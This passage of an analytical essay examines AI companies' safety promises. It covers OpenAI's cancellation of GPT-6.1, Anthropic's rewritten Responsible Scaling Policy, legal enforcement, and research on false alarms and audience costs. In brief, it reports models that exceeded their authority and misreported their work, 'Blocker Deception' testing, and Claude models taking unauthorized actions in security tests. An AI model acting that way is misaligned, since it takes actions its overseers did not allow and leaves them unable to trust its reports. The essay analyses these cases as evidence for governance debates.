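If a revenue-first company would cancel it 60% of the time, because customers would hate it, the probability rises only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The cancellation also did less harm than it first appeared to. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the canceled generation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists its prices. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new top model than they would have with an October launch.

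Experts outside OpenAI had welcomed its August decision to slow down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate and told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressures and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

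Verification is even harder for outsiders. Researchers can test a released model and dispute the company's description of it, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't test a model the company withholds. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for how badly GPT-6.1 behaved, and they couldn't have known if OpenAI had canceled it partly for another reason, such as high running costs. The decision would have been much easier to assess if OpenAI had published GPT-6.1's scores on the two evaluations and the standard it had failed to meet.

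### The release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks after the cancellation. This time most paying customers did not have to wait. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got both models the same day, in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, and that developers got them through the API.

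OpenAI rated both new models Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so it had not decided that they were less dangerous. GPT-6 Sol, released in September, was rated only High. Eleven weeks earlier, the Critical rating had applied to one flagship model, and now it also applied to a model for everyday work priced at $2 per million input tokens. Unlike GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

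OpenAI justified the wider access by pointing to stricter safeguards against hacking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interfere with some security research. OpenAI was letting more people use a Critical model immediately while restricting what they could do with it, which is consistent with its September position that a Critical model is safe to sell with adequate safeguards.

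Safeguards against hackers do not address the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, however, because a model can exceed its authority and misreport its work even when the user is honest. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI was still testing for dishonesty. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations that Jain named. Customers could not tell from a good score for GPT-6.2 alone whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or measured it differently.

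OpenAI's employees can judge best because they can see the canceled model as well as the released ones. By August, several people who had worked on safety or ethics had left the company, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Axios did not give their reasons, so their departures are not evidence that they thought the models unsafe. But Freedman believed that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused in August. If so, the company had a practical reason to slow down, regardless of public opinion, because it needs those researchers to build its next model.

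## What is a safety promise worth if the company can rewrite it?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra partly because its safety framework required better safeguards. But OpenAI wrote that framework and was already rewriting it, and other companies can change theirs too. In the best-documented case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, then withdrew the promise in February 2026.

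### The 2023 promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude was then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

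Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for those models' safety level. It would test a model each time effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could replace a test that had overstated the danger, but if the danger was real, it would resume training only once the safeguards were in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

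Anthropic never presented the policy as permanent. At the launch, it wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". The board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. But Anthropic also encouraged people to take its commitment to pause seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, it called that commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

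### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if competitors are far behind or are more careful |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for ASL-3 models | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Anthropic to define them before it reached each level | Strictest ones become recommendations to the industry |
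| Finances | Plan for a possible pause | No such clause |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Whatever each level required | A public Roadmap of nonbinding goals |

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the remaining conditions for a delay. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own precautions are worse than theirs.

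Neither condition covers a close race against one careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most. The evidence about competitors would also be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, all careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

The older policy had an exception for competition too. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opened with a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

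Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite reversed the company's default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors are careful or far behind. This matters because Anthropic often won't know what its competitors are doing, and under the old rule that uncertainty would have left the strong safeguards in place.

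Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for a year and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The old rule would have required a similar document but would not have required a pause.

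The Risk Reports are probably the most useful addition. They cover Anthropic's public models and the riskiest ones it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it has to describe those competitors, and the board and the Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained such decisions in a structured way. But Anthropic writes the reports, decides what to redact and grades its own progress. It must get an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk.

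The Roadmap will be only as useful as its goals are demanding. By April 2, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic had met two goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and the other was to finish an internal report. Starting a project is much easier than succeeding at it, but Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones.

### Four amendments by July

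Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026 but did not restore the pledge to pause. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which it described as a clarification. This wording commits the company only to considering a pause. Later that month, Anthropic strengthened oversight by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

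The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) tightened some disclosure rules and loosened others. Anthropic now has to disclose that it has redacted something from a public Risk Report. But it has to show the unredacted report to only 200 or more employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

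Anthropic also changed what "highly capable" means. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, probably because of AI. A model might not qualify if a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools restored it, even though AI would then be doing a great deal of the research. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that a steady pace is not a sign of runaway acceleration. But the compulsory outside review and the conditions for a delay both depend on this definition, so a narrower one could postpone them.

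### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that if it paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Whether the argument works depends on how competitors would react. Suppose Anthropic's new models add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and it has four serious competitors. A pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk from those competitors by more than half a point each, on average. That could happen if Anthropic's best researchers left for less careful companies, or if competitors stopped copying its safeguards. But a pause might also make competitors safer, because they would have less reason to hurry. Nobody has measured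 either effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the second effect in November, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The length of the pause also matters. In the personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy would soon have required the company to protect its models from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of such security as "currently not possible". This is a good argument against promising to pause until the problem is solved, but a much weaker one against pausing for a few weeks, which Anthropic did with some of its training that summer without losing its place among the leading companies.

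Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade governments to act. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models gave little help in making biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing on such evidence would "look deluded and over-alarmist". Williams and Freund, however, thought a pause would be a credible signal and could prompt action. They doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, outside experts mostly praised it, but that pause was short and followed a real attack, so it doesn't settle whether a pause would persuade governments.

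Anthropic's best argument is that its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to stop work. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A promise is less useful if it gives the company a reason to misread its own tests. But Anthropic could have removed much of that incentive by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. In version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still make the final decision.

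### Should Anthropic have seen this coming?

Critics reply that everyone knew in 2023 that AI companies were competing. Anthropic certainly did, since it said in a footnote to the first version of its policy that it would not use other companies' dangerous models to justify its own, because that could lead to a "race to the bottom". Karnofsky had also helped METR develop the idea of such policies. In its introductory post that year, METR asked what would happen if the policies slowed down careful companies while "others rush forward", and suggested writing in an exception. The exception Anthropic included in 2023 was much narrower.

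Competition was therefore not new evidence. Karnofsky mostly agrees. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly committed to pausing. In the new policy, however, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Both reasons may have played a part, but citing a collective action problem puts more of the blame on circumstances than admitting to design flaws does.

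Other reasons fit the evidence better. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic could not have known all this in 2023, though it could have suspected it.

The old promise achieved something while it lasted. Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. The safeguards also needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. He thinks this pressure came mostly from the embarrassment of missing the goal, not from the threat of a pause. This explanation is an insider's opinion, although the safeguards do exist.

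Anthropic had also loosened the policy several times before 2026. In 2024 it admitted to a few lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define tests for ASL-4 before it had ASL-3 models. In its online log, Anthropic called that version's changes "minor updates" and left this one out, although it listed it in the policy's own changelog. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what the standard had to prevent. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some were good, such as that rushing tests makes them worse. But if a company often relaxes its rules as they start to apply, people have less reason to rely on the next one.

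Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Their final judgment depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy. That is reasonable, but the history of the old policy is some of the best available evidence of how Anthropic will carry out the new one.

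### From "no pause needed" to "we must slow"

Anthropic's public position on slowing down changed several times after the rewrite. In June 2026 it published a report on AI systems that speed up AI research. According to a critical Tech Trenches blog post, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company said in the report that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. If that account is right, the campaign group ControlAI gave its response an accurate title, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*.

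On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its second pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company.

Anthropic then disclosed on September 1 that it had paused some work after all. Its models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests, in three incidents it made public in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and halted the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The August statement was about whether the models'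 abilities required a pause, while these pauses gave Anthropic time to improve its monitoring and test environments. The two are compatible, but anyone who read only the August statement would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing.

In mid-September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

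Anthropic could in February drop its promise to pause alone, and in September ask everyone to slow down, without contradicting itself. A fishing crew can likewise support a catch limit for the whole fleet and still refuse to stay in port alone, since the other boats would take the fish.

The August statement is harder to reconcile with the September essay. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough, not that competitors would take advantage of a pause. A month later, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that risk prevention needed time to catch up. If Anthropic's safeguards were sufficient, the reason to slow down must have been other companies' models or future ones. Amodei did write that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, which is a reason to worry about future models. But Anthropic must have known most of this in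 mid-August, so new evidence can't fully explain why its message changed.

A company that promises to slow down if others do gives up nothing until someone can verify that they have. The promise could still help bring about an agreement if enough companies make it. In February, Karnofsky denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that some would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains if only the other holds back. An agreement is possible if each side would rather have everyone slow down than no one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay, so either they have that preference or they thought they would lose nothing by saying so.

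Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. Karnofsky, however, had argued in February that an offer of a draw is most believable when it comes from whoever is ahead. A leading company's proposal may be good and also benefit the company, which is a reason to let someone else write the rules.

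In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and control over the general pace. He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is unilateral, but he gave no test for when it would apply.

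Amodei's proposed speed limit was a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic already had a 14-day version in operation. The company was therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter as long as it wanted everyone to wait together. This gap is consistent with its argument about competition, but the 14-day wait also shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its competitors. By December, the November proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

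### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI has reserved a similar freedom. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

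OpenAI's clause is narrower than the exception Anthropic adopted in 2024. It applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic could have acted when a competitor was about to reach a threshold. OpenAI also promised to tell the public.

The clause could still lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. If one company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level. A third company with a similar clause could then cite two competitors instead of one to justify lowering its safeguards. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Each company could also argue that lowering its own safeguards makes little difference, reasoning that Anthropic rejected in its 2023 footnote.

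### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights and publishing reports on the models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

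OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The audit measured whether outsiders could see that a company had kept its promise. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. A low score is still a problem, since outsiders can't tell a company that keeps a promise quietly from one that has forgotten it. The commitments were also vague, so Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping them.

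In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from late 2025, reviewers graded companies' overall safety practices, and no company got better than a C+. The grades don't show whether companies kept their promises, because a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development.

### Which promises have legal force?

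California's SB 53 bans false statements about safety frameworks and also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A company can still weaken its framework, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, the public may learn of it after it takes effect. The law would be stronger if companies had to give notice before weakening a promise and the old promise still applied to models already in training.

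The RSP may not be the framework California can enforce. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the RSP, the attorney general might have to show that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. That would be hard if Anthropic had sincerely intended to keep the promise and later changed its mind.

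Some of Anthropic's additions also look less generous in light of the law. Williams and Freund point out that much of the information in its Risk Reports resembles what California and the EU already expect companies to give regulators. Anthropic's main concession was to make that information public.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can't remove this duty by rewriting its own framework. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading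 information.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices of any kind, though it has no special law for AI safety promises. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The inquiry does not mean that either company broke the law. A deception case would be easier to make about a present fact, such as "this safeguard is switched on", than about a promise to pause at some future point. To challenge such a promise, the FTC would probably need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or kept advertising it after deciding to drop it.

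## Do reversals and false alarms make later warnings less believable?

Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" when people who have experienced false alarms respond less to the next warning. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf attacks. Critics of AI companies expect a similar effect when a company calls a model dangerous, sells it a few months later, and nothing terrible follows.

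### How much should a quiet release change a reader's mind?

GPT-2's uneventful release was only weak evidence about whether OpenAI had needed to delay it, and for the same reason, an uneventful release is weak evidence about whether a company's warning was sincere. In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks it equally likely that a company warns only about real dangers and that it warns for publicity. The company adds safeguards to a model it has warned about and releases it, and no harm follows. If that outcome had an 80% chance with a sincere company and a 95% chance with one seeking publicity, then by Bayes' rule the reader's belief that the company is sincere falls only from 50% to about 46%.

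But suppose the danger was so great, or the safeguards so weak, that a sincere company would have avoided visible harm only 20% of the time. The probability then falls to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 17%

A company damages its credibility most if it predicts disaster, releases the model with weak safeguards, and no disaster comes. If it says its safeguards are excellent, it loses much less credibility, but its warning becomes very hard to disprove.

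With the first set of numbers, each quiet release multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 0.80/0.95, so the probability that it is sincere falls to about 30% after five such releases and about 15% after ten. If quiet releases are the only evidence, a reader is therefore right to become a little more skeptical each time.

Readers usually have other evidence, such as tests by outside experts. Suppose these experts confirm the danger in 70% of cases when the company is sincere and in 10% when it wants publicity. If they confirm it this time, a reader who was 46% confident that the company was sincere should become about 86% confident. One independent test can outweigh one uneventful release, so it mattered that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities itself.

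Real readers don't have these probabilities in mind, and they might react much more or much less strongly than Bayes' rule implies. The best evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from research on weather warnings.

### False alarms in the laboratory

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment on false alarms in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiment more fully in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, analyzing the decisions of 354 students over 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%.

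A computerized aid advised the students when to salt. LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the aid recommended salting, and also gave half of the advised groups the probability of frost. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Frosts missed | Money left if followed | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probabilities |
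|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students trusted the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, which is a cry-wolf effect. Averaged over both formats, trust ratings rose from 2.33 with the most false alarms to 2.76 with the fewest, a little under half a standard deviation. But the aid they trusted most gave the worst advice. It missed 11 of the 18 frosts and would have left anyone who followed it with nothing. Students also followed it least, and it had no influence on their decisions compared with those of students who got no advice.

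An AI company that tries to protect its credibility by not warning about uncertain dangers will raise fewer false alarms and may well be trusted more. But it will also fail to warn about more of the real dangers.

Telling the students the probability worked better than giving fewer warnings. At the 20% threshold, it led them to follow the advice more and make better decisions. Their trust also rose by 0.41 points, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving probabilities had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. The experiment doesn't show how people treat a source that is usually right, because more than half of the recommendations were false alarms even in the best group.

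*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received a forecast and 500 points, which were worth real money, then said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. One group received accurate forecasts, though about a quarter of the warnings were false alarms by chance. Another group received forecasts that exaggerated the risk, and about 58% of those warnings were false.

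When a warning came in the last season, the first group offered 330 points on average. The second group offered 305, about 8% (0.2 standard deviations) less, even though false alarms had been more than twice as common for that group. The probability in the forecast affected people's offers more than past false alarms did.

A third group received forecasts that understated the risk, so bad seasons often came without warning. When they did get a warning, they offered 349 points, more than the group with accurate forecasts. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected any kind of inaccuracy to lower trust in the whole system. The participants did trust the forecasts less, but they seem to have concluded that the real danger was greater than the forecasters admitted.

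### Tornadoes, floods and high waves

Laboratory experiments put only a few points or dollars at stake, but *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examines deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

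This is the most worrying result in the field, but Black and Ashley point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that there was no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible. Simmons and Sutter inferred this from the casualties. People in places with many false alarms may also differ in income, housing or experience of storms, and a statistical analysis can't account for every such difference.

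Surveys have had mixed results. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people there said they had taken protective action. But the paper also cites an earlier national survey in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

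One reason for the weak effect may be that people don't know how often past warnings were false alarms. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, about 87% of tornado warnings had been false alarms, but residents put the figure at 39% on average, and their estimates had no correlation with the actual rates. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, also found no significant relationship between actual and perceived false alarm rates.

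People who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate in the Kyushu survey, but slightly more likely to have protected themselves in the American one. Perhaps the Americans who paid most attention to warnings both noticed more false alarms and took more precautions. A survey can't show which belief or habit came first.

Lim and colleagues found that false alarms also increased relief and gratitude, while anger hardly changed. About 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. People don't always predict their own behavior well, but these answers don't suggest that the public feels cheated whenever a storm misses.

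In June 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered coastal residents to evacuate because powerful waves were forecast. Hundreds left, the damage was limited, and some people complained of an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, noted that one buoy had recorded a wave of about 10 meters, so the forecasters were right about the waves even though the flooding was less than feared. They read the research as showing that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond to later warnings, as long as people understand the basis for the warning.

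A less optimistic briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms have become less effective at prompting action over time, though it agrees that openness can reduce skepticism. The studies leave the size of the effect uncertain. They indicate that one or two false alarms are unlikely to destroy a warning system's effectiveness, but years of them may still lead to deaths.

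### Leaders who threaten and back down

A forecaster whose alarm proves false has made a mistake but hasn't reversed a statement. Political scientists have tested the effects of reversals on leaders who make a threat and don't carry it out. They call the resulting loss of support at home an audience cost.

Past cases are a poor guide to how much reversals and false alarms damage credibility. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) explains that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for empty threats avoid making them, so the cases that would bring the heaviest penalties rarely occur. AI companies that fear ridicule may likewise phrase their warnings so cautiously that they never have to retract them.

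Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the leader's behavior at random. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz described a foreign invasion to Americans in opinion surveys. Some read that the president had stayed out of it, and others that the president had threatened to intervene and then hadn't. The outcome abroad was the same, but people disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president "saying one thing and doing another". The figure was 61% after excluding those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation.

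Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backed down from a threat lost less support when citing new information. Levy and colleagues repeated the test with 2,226 people and added the opposite reversal, in which the president promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. Both reversals reduced support, but abandoning the threat reduced it more. Citing new information helped in both cases, but it helped much more when the president abandoned a threat, and that president even gained support.

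These two reversals roughly match two kinds of reversal by AI companies. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it withdrew a commitment to act, like a president who abandons a threat. A company that says it won't release a model and then does is like a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. If the comparison holds, people will more readily accept new evidence as a company's reason for dropping a pledge to act than for releasing a model it had said it would withhold. But the comparison is loose because sending soldiers to war is much graver than selling software.

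In these experiments, the president simply said that there was new information. The participants couldn't check this, but the excuse still worked. This shows that explanations persuade people, but not that they have to be true to do so. A company's critics, by contrast, can look up what it knew and when, as they did when Anthropic cited competition as a reason for rewriting its safety policy.

People's views of a leader seem to affect how they judge a reversal less than one might expect. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down, and that a stated justification reduced the penalty.

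How people react to a reversal depends partly on what they stand to gain from it. Clark reports in *Trade Rage* that when an American president threatened to raise tariffs, people disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. Customers waiting for a restricted AI model might likewise be annoyed by the warning but pleased by the reversal, and think no worse of the company for changing its mind.

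*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a later attempt to repeat Levy and colleagues' work, concluded that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated, or may depend on the period and context. The finding that reversals reduce support is therefore less secure than the number of experiments suggests.

Nearly all of these experiments also measure whether people approve of the leader, but a voter can disapprove of a president and still believe the next threat. Levy and colleagues came closest to testing whether reversals make later warnings less believable. They found that worry about the credibility of future American promises explained much of the punishment for both kinds of reversal, while doubts about the president's competence explained less.

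### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is fragile because bad news affects it more than good news does. He asked 103 students to rate how each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. The items that reduced trust had much stronger effects than those that increased it.

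This need not be a bias. Suppose an honest company keeps 99% of its promises and a dishonest one keeps 80%, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. One kept promise raises the probability of honesty from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

while one broken promise lowers it to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

The company would then have to keep about fourteen promises in a row to get back to 50%. Dishonest companies also keep most of their promises, so a kept promise is only weak evidence of honesty. A clear breach is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest companies rarely commit one.

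The calculation works only if people agree that there has been a breach. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested Slovic's idea in a British survey about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people interpreted the news according to what they already thought of the technology. Someone who already believes that AI companies exaggerate will see the release of a restricted model as a breach, though an admirer of the company may see a promise kept.

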